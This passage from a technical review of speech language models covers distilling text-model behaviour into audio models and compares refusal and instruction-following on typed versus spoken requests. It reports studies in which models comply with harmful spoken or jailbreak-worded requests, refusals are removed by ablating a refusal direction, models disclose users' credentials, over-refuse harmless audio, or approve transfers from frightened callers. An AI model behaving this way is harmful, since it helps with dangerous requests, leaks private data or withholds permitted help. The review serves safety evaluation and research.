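Developers of full-scale models adopted the approach within months. iFlytek, a Chinese speech company, describes one version in its *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026). After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answers tens of thousands of requests in both spoken and written form, and a frozen text-only teacher scores both sets of answers, much as in X-OPD. The finished model scored 90.35 on VoiceBench, against 87.80 for the similarly sized Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash. The report gives no score from before this step, so it is unclear how much the step contributed.

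Spark-Audio's loss compares teacher and student only on the teacher's 64 most likely words at each position, after rescaling each model's probabilities on those words to add up to 1. This takes less computation than using the whole vocabulary, but a student that gives half its probability to a word outside the 64 can still have a loss of zero if it divides the other half among them in the same proportions as the teacher. X-OPD's score would include a large penalty for such a word as soon as the student used it.

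Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) uses on-policy distillation to merge skills from several teachers into one student, not to match text-mode behaviour. The teachers, each a specialist in a task such as transcription or telling speakers apart, score the student's answers.

### Gaps in commercial voice models

Cao and colleagues ran the same three tests on commercial models. Each cell gives the score on speech and then on text.

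| Model | BIG Bench Audio | Audio MultiChallenge | VoiceBench | Average drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 88.5 / 90.3 | 24.6 / 32.1 | 89.7 / 92.6 | 9.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.4 / 98.5 | 26.4 / 43.2 | 86.1 / 94.3 | 21.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8 / 95.3 | 42.7 / 49.2 | 92.2 / 95.3 | 10.57 |

The gaps are about as large as Qwen3-Omni's, so large budgets and private data had not closed them. The rows are not quite comparable. GPT-4o's text scores come from a separate text model released about half a year earlier, while Gemini is compared with its own text mode, so its gap leaves out any forgetting.

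These models are now old. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, which tracks current systems, lists several above 99% on Big Bench Audio and Google's Gemini 4 Live at 98.3%, so the best systems can have almost no gap left on this test. Much of the rise seems to come from letting the model reason before it speaks. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scores 71.8% at its minimal reasoning setting and 96.6% at its high one. The leaderboard has no text scores for comparison. Its scores also can't be compared directly with those in Cao and colleagues' table, because it lists a GPT-4o audio model at 54.3%, while they measured 88.5%.

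The gap is larger on longer tasks. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks taken from a text benchmark. The agent must follow the company's written policy and leave its database in the right state, so the tasks test obedience to instructions as well as ability. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Voice agents completed 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% with noise and varied accents. Sierra, the software company that built the benchmark, later reported in *𝜏-voice* that the top voice-agent score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, while the best text models were still at about 85%.

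On version 2.0 of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis lists the voice model Phonic 1.1 at 82.8%, Gemini 4 Live at 75.0% and GPT-Realtime-2.1 at 45.7%. The older text figure may not apply to this version, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain, though it is clearly much smaller for some products than for others. These scores also compare different companies' models, so they show how far voice products trail the best text products, which is a looser comparison than measuring a speech model against its own backbone.

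Some of the gain comes from passing questions to a text model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* describes a voice model that keeps the conversation going while a separate frontier model, GPT-5.5 at launch, works on the harder questions. *One Model Talks Another One Thinks* reports that the system scored 84.2% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 45.3% for OpenAI's previous voice mode. For delegated questions, the design resembles a cascade, and whatever alignment the frontier model has applies to its part of the answer. The voice model still decides what to delegate and answers everything else itself.

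Matching a text model's answers is a drawback when the speaker's tone of voice matters. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two Qwen3.5-Omni models in calls where the caller's delivery contradicted the words. All four acted on the words, approving bank transfers that callers had authorised in frightened voices and ending calls with crying people who insisted that nothing was wrong. The training of these products is mostly secret, so the failures can't be traced to distillation. But CORD and X-OPD both use teachers that read only the transcript, and such a teacher would score a frightened caller's request the same as a calm one.

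## TGSLM and JO-OPD: when the model also answers aloud

Every method described so far trains a model to write its answers. The simplest way to make such a model talk is to have a separate synthesiser read the text aloud, which leaves the words unchanged. But the synthesiser can't start until it has enough text (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Preserving Speech-to-Text LLM Capabilities in Speech-to-Speech Generation*). Many newer models instead generate the speech themselves while they compose the answer. Generating speech this way makes response matching harder, because a text teacher makes no predictions about sounds for the model to match, and because producing the sounds can change the words.

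### Why the model has to write

Response matching compares two sets of next-word probabilities, but a model that emits sound usually predicts the next audio code instead of the next word. A program called a codec turns the sound wave into a sequence of these numbered codes. With Mimi, the encoder that SALAD used, each step covers 80 milliseconds, so a word lasting half a second takes about six steps. The text teacher assigns no probability to these codes, so the KL divergence can't be computed.

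Earlier work found ways around this. Align-SLM has the speech model produce several spoken continuations of a prompt, uses a language model to score their meaning, and applies direct preference optimisation to the better and worse ones. The student therefore learns from the text model only through preferences between whole answers. In *Efficient Interleaved Speech Modeling through Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the teacher is a larger speech model, SpiritLM. The student can match that teacher directly, but it inherits a speech model's behaviour rather than a text model's.

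The third option is to have the model write text as it speaks. In *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) trained versions of one small model on matched data. One produced only text, one only speech, and one speech with an internal text stream running slightly ahead of it. The text stream made the spoken continuations much more coherent, though the voice matched the original speaker a little less well. During training the text improved first and the speech followed, which suggests that the model learned to plan in words and then speak the plan.

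Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, studied models trained on sequences that mix speech and text. They could read the written form of the word being spoken from the models' middle layers, although nobody had trained the models to transcribe. This helps to explain why a text backbone is useful to a speech model, but a teacher needs explicit predictions of the next word.

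### TGSLM: write a word, then say it

Chou, Zhou and Livescu built their next model, the Text-Guided Speech LM (TGSLM), to supply those predictions. They started from the 600-million-parameter base version of Alibaba's Qwen3, as *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* describes. TGSLM receives the opening of an utterance as audio, with no transcript. After a marker to continue, it alternates between writing a word and speaking it until the utterance ends. In training, the researchers aligned each recording with its words and placed the marker at a random word boundary.

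The teacher is the original Qwen3, frozen. For each word that TGSLM has to write, the teacher reads the true words up to that point and gives its own probabilities for the next one. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next word}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{speech}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}$ is the forward KL divergence from the teacher to TGSLM on the written words. The first two terms form the same blend as in SALAD, with $\lambda$ in place of $\alpha$. The last term covers the sound, which has no teacher and is learned from the recordings. The version called TGSLM-distill also trains on ordinary web text in one batch out of five.

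Writing each word before speaking it improves coherence far more than the teacher does. The researchers had models continue spoken prompts, transcribed the results and measured their perplexity under another language model. A model that produced only speech scored 151.7, and TGSLM without a teacher scored 58.9. Adding the teacher lowered this to 56.9, and also adding web text lowered it to 51.0. Writing the words first reduces log perplexity by 0.95 nats per token, and the teacher reduces it by 0.03.

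The teacher matters more for facts. Known-1000 is a set of factual statements with their endings missing. The researchers had a synthetic voice read the openings, let each model continue aloud, and checked whether a transcript of the continuation contained the correct answer. Each model had five tries.

| Model | Input and output | Right on first try | Right within five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | text to text | 46.8% | 77.9% |
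| TGSLM-distill on that backbone | speech to speech | 9.1% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | text to text | 60.8% | 86.6% |
| TGSLM-Large-distill on that backbone | speech to speech | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| Llama-Mimi, 8 billion parameters | speech to speech, no written words | 0.9% | 2.9% |

The distilled models do much better than a far larger model that never writes text, but on the first try they recall only 19% and 28% as many facts as their own backbones. The model may mishear the prompt, lose the fact during training, or pronounce a name so badly that the transcriber misses it, and the test doesn't separate these causes.

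Training on web text alone recovered part of the lost knowledge, and distillation recovered more. Recall generally rose with $\lambda$. Scores on StoryCloze, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a story, followed a similar trend in both speech and text. Recall also improved when the prompt and the answer were both text, although the distillation had used only spoken openings. The teacher evidently limits forgetting here, as it did in SALAD.

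The researchers tested whether a teacher that reads only words would make the model's speech less expressive. They had Google's Gemini write sets of three sentences with the same neutral opening, such as "I noticed that the bread in the kitchen", and happy, sad and angry endings. A synthetic voice spoke each sentence with the matching emotion. The models received only the spoken opening and continued it aloud, and a classifier then labelled the emotion in the continuation. The label matched the intended emotion for 57.7% of continuations from TGSLM without a teacher and 57.4% with one, compared with 55.9% for the speech-only model and about 33% for guessing.

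Within those averages, the score for anger fell from 43.3% to 34.8%, though with only 96 sets of sentences the uncertainty is about five points either way. The overall result makes sense because the loss uses the teacher to correct only the written words, while the model learns the voice from recordings. The transcript-only optimum still applies to the words, but this test did not examine them.

TGSLM is built on base models without instruction tuning, and the researchers leave dialogue and instruction following to future work, so it is not an assistant and has no refusals to inherit. It does provide a place where a text model can correct a speaking model word by word.

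### The output-mode gap

A model that writes text internally while it speaks may still write worse than it would if it produced only text. In TGSLM, and in larger models that mix written words and audio codes in a single sequence, each new word depends on all the audio the model has produced so far. A text model never had such audio in its context.

Tan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models*, measured the cost in two open models of this kind, Step-Audio-2-mini and Baichuan-Audio-Instruct. They gave a model the same recorded question twice, once asking for a written answer and once for an answer that it wrote and spoke together. The output-mode gap is

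$$\Delta = \text{accuracy}(\text{text, writing only}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{text, writing and speaking}).$$

Both terms are scored on written words, so pronunciation doesn't affect them. On Spoken-MQA, a set of 1,402 spoken mathematics questions, Step-Audio-2-mini got 75.3% right when it only wrote and 32.5% when it also spoke, a gap of 42.9 points. On a spoken version of GSM8K, the gap was 29.7 points. In the CORD study, the same model lost 16.7 points when it heard GSM8K questions instead of reading them, though that study used different recordings.

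A speech model can therefore write nearly the same answer to a recording as to its transcript and still give a much worse answer once it speaks. The loss depends on the task. On 1,000 reasoning questions recorded by people, when Step-Audio-2-mini gave short answers, the text it produced while speaking scored 8.2 points lower than its written answers. When Tan and colleagues told it to reason step by step, its written answers improved slightly, but the text it produced while speaking got worse, and the gap grew to 19.0 points. This fits the idea that a long history of audio codes disrupts the text the model writes.

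A limit on answer length may also explain part of the gap. Step-Audio-2-mini could produce at most 4,096 tokens per answer, and in speaking mode the audio codes counted toward that limit. Baichuan-Audio's limit counted only text, and its gaps were smaller, at 12.4 and 10.4 points. But the two models differ in other ways, and Tan and colleagues do not report how many answers reached the limit.

### JO-OPD: the silent model corrects the speaking one

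Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation (JO-OPD) trains a model's speaking mode to match its writing mode, which behaves better. The model being trained, called the student, answers a recorded request in speaking mode, producing a mixture of words and audio codes. A frozen copy of the original model then receives the same recording in writing mode. For each word of the answer, the copy receives the student's earlier words, without the audio codes, and predicts probabilities for the next word. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's, while the student's input still includes its own audio codes. Unlike the teachers in CORD and X-OPD, the copy never receives a transcript, so the method can't correct errors in recognising speech.

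The comparison covers only words, because the teacher produces only text. Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.4 to "forty-two", 0.1 to "forty" and 0.5 to all the audio codes together, while the teacher gives 0.8 and 0.2 to the two words. Over the whole vocabulary, the forward KL divergence is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, and the student could reduce it by giving the audio codes less probability. Rescaled over words alone, the student's probabilities are also 0.8 and 0.2, so the divergence is zero. When Tan and colleagues tried the whole vocabulary, the text on Spoken-MQA was slightly better, but only 11.2% of the spoken answers were right, compared with 36.2% for the usual words-only comparison.

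A second loss keeps the student's predictions of audio codes close to those of the original model. Without it, spoken accuracy on Spoken-MQA dropped to 29.7%.

Tan and colleagues trained on 27,847 requests read by a synthetic voice. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after training. "Written answers" means fine-tuning on answers the model produced in writing mode. The researchers transcribed the spoken answers with Whisper to score them.

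| Model and test | Training | Text, writing only | Text while speaking | Gap | Spoken answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-2-mini, Spoken-MQA | none | 75.32 | 32.45 | 42.87 | 28.67 |
| | written answers | 75.96 | 31.60 | 44.37 | 28.32 |
| | JO-OPD | 75.18 | 58.92 | 16.26 | 36.16 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini, GSM8K | none | 69.22 | 39.50 | 29.72 | 36.16 |
| | written answers | 71.27 | 42.76 | 28.51 | 39.80 |
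| | JO-OPD | 69.90 | 56.86 | 13.04 | 35.25 |
| Baichuan-Audio, Spoken-MQA | none | 66.26 | 53.85 | 12.41 | 50.14 |
| | written answers | 66.12 | 55.56 | 10.56 | 51.57 |
| | JO-OPD | 69.54 | 60.06 | 9.49 | 53.07 |
| Baichuan-Audio, GSM8K | none | 58.23 | 47.84 | 10.39 | 43.82 |
| | written answers | 59.36 | 46.55 | 12.81 | 44.66 |
| | JO-OPD | 58.76 | 48.98 | 9.78 | 46.17 |

JO-OPD cuts Step-Audio-2-mini's gap by more than half on both tests and hardly changes its written answers. Fine-tuning on the written answers does little, probably because they contain no audio codes and so give the model no practice at writing while it speaks. Fine-tuning on the model's own spoken-mode answers widens the gap, to 52.6 points on Spoken-MQA. Much of JO-OPD's benefit comes from training on the teacher's probabilities. When the teacher supplies only its single most likely word, as in BLSP's copied replies,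 the gap on Spoken-MQA narrows only to 36.1 points.

Despite the method's name, the main runs trained on answers the student had produced before training began. In a separate experiment, Tan and colleagues had the student write new answers at intervals during training, which raised its accuracy while speaking by about 2.6 points on Spoken-MQA and 2.7 on GSM8K. This fits the NVIDIA finding that fresh answers help when student and teacher are closely matched.

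JO-OPD improves the model's internal text much more than its spoken answers. On Spoken-MQA, Step-Audio-2-mini's text improved by 26.5 points and its spoken answers by 7.5. On GSM8K, its text improved by 17.4 points and its spoken answers got slightly worse. The gap that matters to a user is between the answer the model would have written and the one it says aloud. JO-OPD narrows this gap by 7.6 points in one of the four comparisons and changes it by less than two points in the others. After training, the model often writes the right answer and then fails to say it. The length limit could be one reason, if the model runs out of tokens before its speech catches up with its text.

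### Keeping the writing untouched

PRIME-Speech, by Hu and colleagues, prevents the output-mode gap instead of repairing it. It freezes a Microsoft speech-input model and adds a branch that generates audio from one of its middle layers. The branch receives the model's text and internal states but sends nothing back, so speaking can't change what the model writes. On the spoken reasoning questions of BIG Bench Audio, the original model scored 66.5, while PRIME-Speech scored 66.2 in writing and 63.4 in speech. Two versions that also adjusted the language model to help it speak scored only about 53 in writing.

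A separate speaking component doesn't guarantee a faithful spoken answer. Qwen3-Omni has one, yet in the same comparison it scored 83.7 in writing and 72.0 in speech. PRIME-Speech preserves the original text model's behavior on the output side, as a frozen backbone does on the input side. Any refusal in the original model's text is still there, but the audio branch must say it correctly.

### Instructions and refusals in spoken answers

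Neither the TGSLM paper nor the JO-OPD paper tests refusals or instruction following in spoken answers. JO-OPD's training requests include general instructions, but its tests are mathematics and reasoning questions with a single right answer. If speaking can cause a model to make mistakes in a calculation, it might also make the model less likely to follow a rule or refuse a request than it would be in writing. Two other studies have some evidence on this.

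Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) tested four models in *Audio MultiChallenge*, the benchmark that X-OPD later used. On average, the models passed 19.4% of the conversations when they only wrote and 16.8% when they also spoke. The judge read only the text of each answer, so this is close to an output-mode gap. On the 120 conversations that test whether a model keeps to earlier instructions, the average fell from 21.9% to 17.5%. Three of the models did worse when speaking, and OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio did slightly better, passing four more conversations.

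Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tested refusals directly. They paired 2,902 harmful spoken requests with video from the user's point of view, as from smart glasses, and collected text and speech answers from six models. For five of them, the share of unsafe answers differed by less than one percentage point between text and speech. For the sixth, Baichuan-Omni-1.5, it rose from 66.2% in text to 72.9% in speech. Han and colleagues link larger gaps to models that generate audio codes one after another, as the models with the output-mode gap also do, but one model is weak evidence for a general rule. All six models also answered about two thirds or more of the requests unsafely in text alone, which left few refusals that could be lost in speech.

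## VoiceBench: whether helpfulness and refusals carry over to spoken requests

Most of the systems described so far have a score on VoiceBench, but studies usually report only the average across its tests. That average hides a large difference between scores for refusing harmful requests and scores for following instructions. In *VoiceBench*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024) also ran many of the models on typed versions of the same items, so their results for text and speech can be compared directly.

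### What the tests contain

Chen and colleagues built VoiceBench from existing text benchmarks. They had GPT-4o rewrite anything hard to pronounce and Google's speech synthesiser read the text aloud. Only two sets of general questions use recordings of real people. The models answer in writing, so the scores don't depend on how well they speak.

The harmful requests come from AdvBench, a public set of 520 blunt demands for dangerous or abusive material. They average 12 words, or about five seconds of speech. A program counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". The instructions come from IFEval, whose requests each include a rule about the form of the answer. Chen and colleagues kept 345 of these, dropping any that had at least 50 words or would be hard to convey by voice. The remaining tests cover factual questions, multiple-choice questions and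 open questions whose answers GPT-4o mini marks out of 5.

Lu and colleagues tested DeSTA2.5-Audio on a later version of VoiceBench, which has nine tests, and collected scores for other models. The overall score is the plain average of the nine, with marks out of 5 scaled to 100, so the refusal test counts for one ninth of it.

| System | Harmful requests refused (%) | Instructions followed (%) | Open questions (out of 5) | Overall |
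|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade: Whisper and Llama 3.1 8B | 98.08 | 69.53 | 4.53 | 77.48 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 98.27 | 66.42 | 4.41 | 74.52 |
| DeSTA2 | 98.27 | 52.63 | 4.36 | 69.31 |
| DiVA | 98.27 | 39.15 | 3.67 | 57.39 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 98.65 | 76.02 | 4.78 | 86.75 |
| VITA-1.5 | 97.69 | 38.14 | 4.21 | 64.53 |
| Phi-4 | 100.00 | 45.35 | 3.81 | 64.32 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 88.08 | 25.92 | 3.97 | 56.48 |
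| Qwen2-Audio | 96.73 | 26.33 | 3.74 | 55.80 |
| Moshi | 44.23 | 10.12 | 2.01 | 29.51 |

DiVA and the two DeSTA models each refused 511 of the 520 harmful requests. The cascade, a text model that reads a transcript, refused 510. The three distilled models differ widely on instructions. DeSTA2.5-Audio scored 3 points below the cascade, which uses the same backbone, and DiVA scored 30 points below it. DeSTA2.5-Audio also receives a transcript, so it works partly as a cascade on spoken instructions.

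The refusal scores are weak evidence for response matching in particular. Qwen2-Audio refused 503 requests, though its developers used preference training on audio instead. Phi-4, which Microsoft had also trained for safety, refused every request. Moshi's low score is hard to interpret because the scoring program looks for stock refusal phrases and counts a confused answer as a failure to refuse. Moshi averaged 2 out of 5 on ordinary questions, so many of its answers to harmful requests may have been useless rather than dangerous.

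### The same requests, typed and spoken

Chen and colleagues' results show that a well-aligned text backbone doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse spoken requests. Each instruction score in the table below is the average of two published accuracies, one for whole requests and one for single instructions.

| System | Refusals, typed (%) | Refusals, spoken (%) | Instructions, typed (%) | Instructions, spoken (%) |
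|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 96.5 | 98.1 | 76.7 | 69.5 |
| DiVA | 99.2 | 98.3 | 72.5 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 96.7 | 96.7 | 33.4 | 26.3 |
| Mini-Omni | 86.4 | 37.1 | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| VITA | 95.2 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 22.8 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 98.5 | 11.4 | 51.0 | 14.9 |

LLaMA-Omni is built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model the cascade uses. It refused nearly every harmful request when typed and about one in nine when spoken, so the model could still refuse, but speech seldom triggered a refusal. AzeroS's adapter trained on raw transcripts failed in a similar way. DiVA refused only five fewer of the 520 requests when they were spoken. That difference means little, because the cascade refused eight more when they were spoken, even though its language model was the same in both conditions.

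DiVA's helpfulness carried over to speech much less well. Over the seven tests in the original benchmark, its average fell from 81.1 on written requests to 55.7 on spoken ones, while the cascade's fell from 81.4 to 79.1. The length of the requests may explain part of DiVA's drop. The harmful requests average 12 words, close to the short sentences DiVA trained on, but the instructions average 31 words and the multiple-choice questions 44 or more. On the multiple-choice questions, DiVA scored no better than guessing. Length can't be the whole explanation, because DiVA's accuracy on factual questions of about seven words also fell, from 74.5% to 51.7%.

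A model also needs to recognize fewer words to refuse a request than to follow its instructions. One or two alarming words may be enough for a correct refusal, but a model that misses the words "in three paragraphs" can't follow that instruction. The high refusal rate is therefore possible even with fairly poor speech recognition.

Speech errors lowered DiVA's scores less than those of other speech models. Chen and colleagues added seven kinds of error, such as repetitions, mispronunciations and mid-sentence corrections, to ordinary questions but not to harmful requests. On average, DiVA's scores fell by 6.5%, Qwen2-Audio's by 11.1% and the cascade's by 2.8%.

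### Emotional voices

*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared typed versions of the same 520 AdvBench requests with recordings in six emotions. A synthesiser kept the speaker constant, and at least three annotators had to agree on the emotion in each clip. The researchers counted answers with no refusal phrase, as VoiceBench does, and also had GPT-4o judge whether each answer gave harmful help.

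| Model | No refusal phrase, typed (%) | No refusal phrase, spoken (%) | Unsafe answer, typed (%) | Unsafe answer, spoken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.69 | 2.92 | 2.88 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.96 | 4.98 | 2.31 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.92 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.92 | 9.94 | 1.35 | 3.39 |
| SALMONN 7B | 19.81 | 86.95 | 23.65 | 28.12 |
| SALMONN 13B | 30.38 | 75.19 | 48.46 | 73.55 |

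DeSTA2.5-Audio behaved almost identically in text and speech. Its rate of answers without a refusal phrase ranged from 1.7% for angry voices to 4.0% for happy ones, a difference of about 12 requests out of 520. Both SALMONN models, which learned from labelled speech tasks, refused far less often in speech. For the smaller one, the result depends on what is counted. It stopped using refusal phrases in most spoken cases, but its share of unsafe answers rose by only 4.5 points, so most of those answers neither refused nor helped.

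Feng and colleagues conclude that moderate emotion is often riskier than strong emotion. This held for five of the ten models, using each model's worst emotion. DeSTA2.5-Audio gave six, seven and three unsafe answers at low, medium and high intensity, too few to support any pattern.

### Other voices and languages

The paired refusal test in *VoxSafeBench* uses harmful requests from 20 subject areas, in English and Chinese. Each request appears as text, as clean speech and as speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and background sounds. For the open models, refusal rates differed by at most 1.6 percentage points between text and clean speech in either language. Qwen3-Omni refused 98.0% of the English requests in writing, 98.2% in clean speech and 98.1% in varied speech. The largest drop from clean to varied speech was 3.4 points, for Gemini 3 Flash in Chinese.

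These requests are as blunt as AdvBench's. When the researchers used requests worded to get round a refusal, Qwen3-Omni refused 44% in English, whether typed or spoken. Kimi-Audio, an open model, refused 78% of written requests and 63% of spoken ones, while Gemini 3 Flash refused 17% of written requests and 48% of spoken ones. A refusal rate near 100% on blunt requests is therefore weak evidence about harder ones, where the rates for text and speech can differ in either direction.

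*RedVox* found larger differences with real voices. Volunteers recorded harmful requests and social stereotypes in five European languages, and the released set has 26 voices. The eight models tested gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of English items and 10.0% of non-English items. Voxtral's share was about 13% in English and reached 28% in Spanish and French. The speaker's gender made no systematic difference, and a non-native English accent had a negligible or statistically insignificant effect on five of the eight models.

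Phi-4, which refused every harmful request in VoiceBench, gave a controversial or unsafe answer to up to 44% of requests in *RedVox*. Nearly a third of the *RedVox* items are stereotypes, such as the claim that women are less logical than men, and a check for refusal phrases can miss bad answers to those. In the spoken condition, the volunteer read the harmful content aloud and typed a short follow-up question, while in the text condition everything was in one message. This difference may explain some of the gap between speech and text in *RedVox*.

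### Harmless requests refused

The scores of DiVA and DeSTA2.5-Audio on ordinary questions suggest that they don't refuse everything, but they could still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. None of the paired refusal tests described above includes such requests, so the tests can't show whether speech makes a model more or less cautious.

The best figure for a response-matched model comes from *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026). Foo and Lee paired 588 spoken harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects, such as a request to write malware with a question about how security teams contain it. DeSTA2.5-Audio refused 87% of the harmful requests and answered at least 80% of the harmless ones. Its refusals therefore depend on what the speaker wants, not just on the subject. Foo and Lee did not report the same rates for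 typed requests.

Sometimes the words alone aren't enough to judge whether a refusal is right. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) mixes harmful-sounding speech with background audio that makes it harmless, such as the sounds of a kitchen, a sports event or a game. Human reviewers judged 95% of a sample to be harmless in context. Across twelve models, refusal rates on these clips ranged from 17.8% (Qwen2-Audio) to 66.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite).

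Based on a calculation from the published scores, Qwen2-Audio refused about 83% of the same speech without the background, so adding the background cut its refusals by 65 points. The model may have understood the scene, or the added sound may have made the speech harder to follow. GPT-Audio refused about 42% without the background and 43% with it, so the scene made almost no difference. A teacher that sees only the transcript would push a student towards GPT-Audio's behaviour.

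Developers can train speech models further to refuse more harmful spoken requests without refusing many more harmless questions. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025) describes training three generations of Qwen audio models on a small audio dataset. The models became safer in three input modes, and their refusal of harmless questions rose by 0.88% on average. But this is extra safety training on speech, not response matching.

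### Speech unlike the training recordings

The response-matching loss is an average over training recordings, so rare kinds of recording barely affect it and missing kinds don't affect it at all. The student in the first section refuses 60% of the time on a request that its teacher refuses 90% of the time, a divergence of 0.23 nats. If one training recording in 10,000 were such a request, this failure would add 0.000023 nats to the average. Such requests are probably even rarer in audiobooks and volunteers' sentences.

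So the loss can't be what teaches these models to refuse weapons requests. The more likely explanation is that training on ordinary speech teaches the adapter to convey words in general, and the backbone then treats a spoken request much as it would treat a typed one. Foo and Lee's main experiment supports this. They measured how strongly a model leans towards refusal by its scores for the first word of the answer,

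$$G = \log\sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} - \log\sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t},$$

where $z_t$ is the score for word $t$, $R$ contains openers of refusals such as "I" and "Sorry", and $C$ contains openers of compliance such as "Sure" and "Here".

One experiment measured the difference between each model's average internal state for harmful requests and its average for harmless ones, at several points inside the model. It then removed that difference and recorded how far $G$ fell on kinds of harm not used to find it. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, removing it inside the backbone lowered $G$ by about 6.0, and removing it at the adapter's output lowered $G$ by 0.07. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a difference found from typed requests alone had 99% as much effect on spoken requests as one found from speech. Refusals thus seem to depend on the inherited text model for both typed and spoken requests.

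The size of the effect is less certain. When Foo and Lee used more naturally worded harmless requests for comparison, the fall in Qwen2.5-Omni shrank from 7.1 to 1.8, so part of the original figure reflected phrasing. They also tested only certain directions in the adapter's output, and all their speech was synthetic. LLaMA-Omni, which they left out because it refused almost nothing, shows that the backbone's machinery helps only if speech reaches it in a usable form.

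For that reason, response matching is unlikely to help much with audio that differs greatly from the training recordings. Audio without transcribable words can weaken refusals, and the teacher has no transcript of it to answer. DeSTA2.5-Audio has training targets for everyday sounds and music, but the questions paired with them are about the audio itself, so they don't teach the model to refuse a harmful request that accompanies a sound or music.

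*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that further training on harmless audio can greatly weaken refusals, even though the model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Methods that update the backbone, such as SALAD and X-OPD, would therefore need a refusal test after training.

### Are refusals decided in the first few words?

DiVA keeps nearly all its refusals but loses almost half its ability to follow spoken instructions. Its state loss applies only where the model chooses the first word of its answer, so matching the first word might be enough to transfer refusals if the text model has already decided whether to refuse by then.

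Research on text models gives this some support. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's judgement of whether a request is harmful is easiest to read in its internal state at the markers that open the assistant's turn, and much harder to read in the words of the answer. DiVA copies its teacher's state just before the first word of the answer, at or next to those markers.

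Foo and Lee's results on speech are also consistent with this. In Qwen2.5-Omni, all 300 refusals began with "I'm", and none of 180 compliant answers began with "I". After they removed the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests, 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals turned into harmful answers, compared with 49% for Voxtral, 10% for Ultravox and none for DeSTA2.5-Audio. Subtracting the average fall in $G$ from each model's average starting value gives about −0.3 for Qwen2.5-Omni, −1.5 for Voxtral, 5.4 for Ultravox and 2.2 for DeSTA2.5-Audio. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio, which still leaned towards refusal at the first word, mostly went on refusing. Foo and Lee caution that the starting values and the falls come from separate runs, so this comparison is only rough.

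VoiceBench can't confirm the hypothesis, because models trained in other ways refuse just as often as DiVA. DeSTA2.5-Audio, for example, learned from every word of its teacher's answers and refused exactly as many requests. DiVA's trouble with instructions may have other causes described above, such as the length of the requests. CORD also found only a weak link between a word's position and how far speech and text diverge there, though it measured this on multiple-choice questions.

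If the hypothesis is right, the drawback of first-word matching grows as text models improve. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a form of preference training that suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. The resulting models resisted better when the opening of a harmful answer had already been written for them. DiVA's loss would not directly train a student to copy that later resistance, but a loss over the whole answer would if the training answers included such cases. Researchers could test this directly by training two students on one backbone, one matched at the first word and the other over whole answers, and comparing them on borderline requests and on answers that had started badly. No published study appears to have done so.

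### Privacy, flattery and honesty

*VoxSafeBench* also has paired text and speech tests of privacy and fairness, and some models worsened more on these when moved to speech than they did on refusing harmful requests. When users asked Gemini 3 Pro to repeat, format or save credentials such as account numbers and passwords, it disclosed them in 23.9% of typed cases and 77.7% of clean spoken ones. Qwen3-Omni disclosed them in about 70% of cases in both text and speech. On English questions that invite a stereotype about competence, Gemini 3 Pro stayed neutral in 69.3% of text cases and 53.2% of spoken ones.

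In other items, the words are harmless and only the voice reveals the risk, such as when a child asks how to use a power drill. Even with a typed system prompt reminding each model to consider who was speaking and what was happening in the background, GPT-4o-Audio answered every child as it would an adult, and Gemini 3 Pro took the child's age into account 39.5% of the time. When the researchers wrote "The speaker is a child" next to the transcript, the best answer from three text models was appropriate 92.5% of the time. Response matching with a teacher that sees only the transcript would train the student to answer children as if they were adults.

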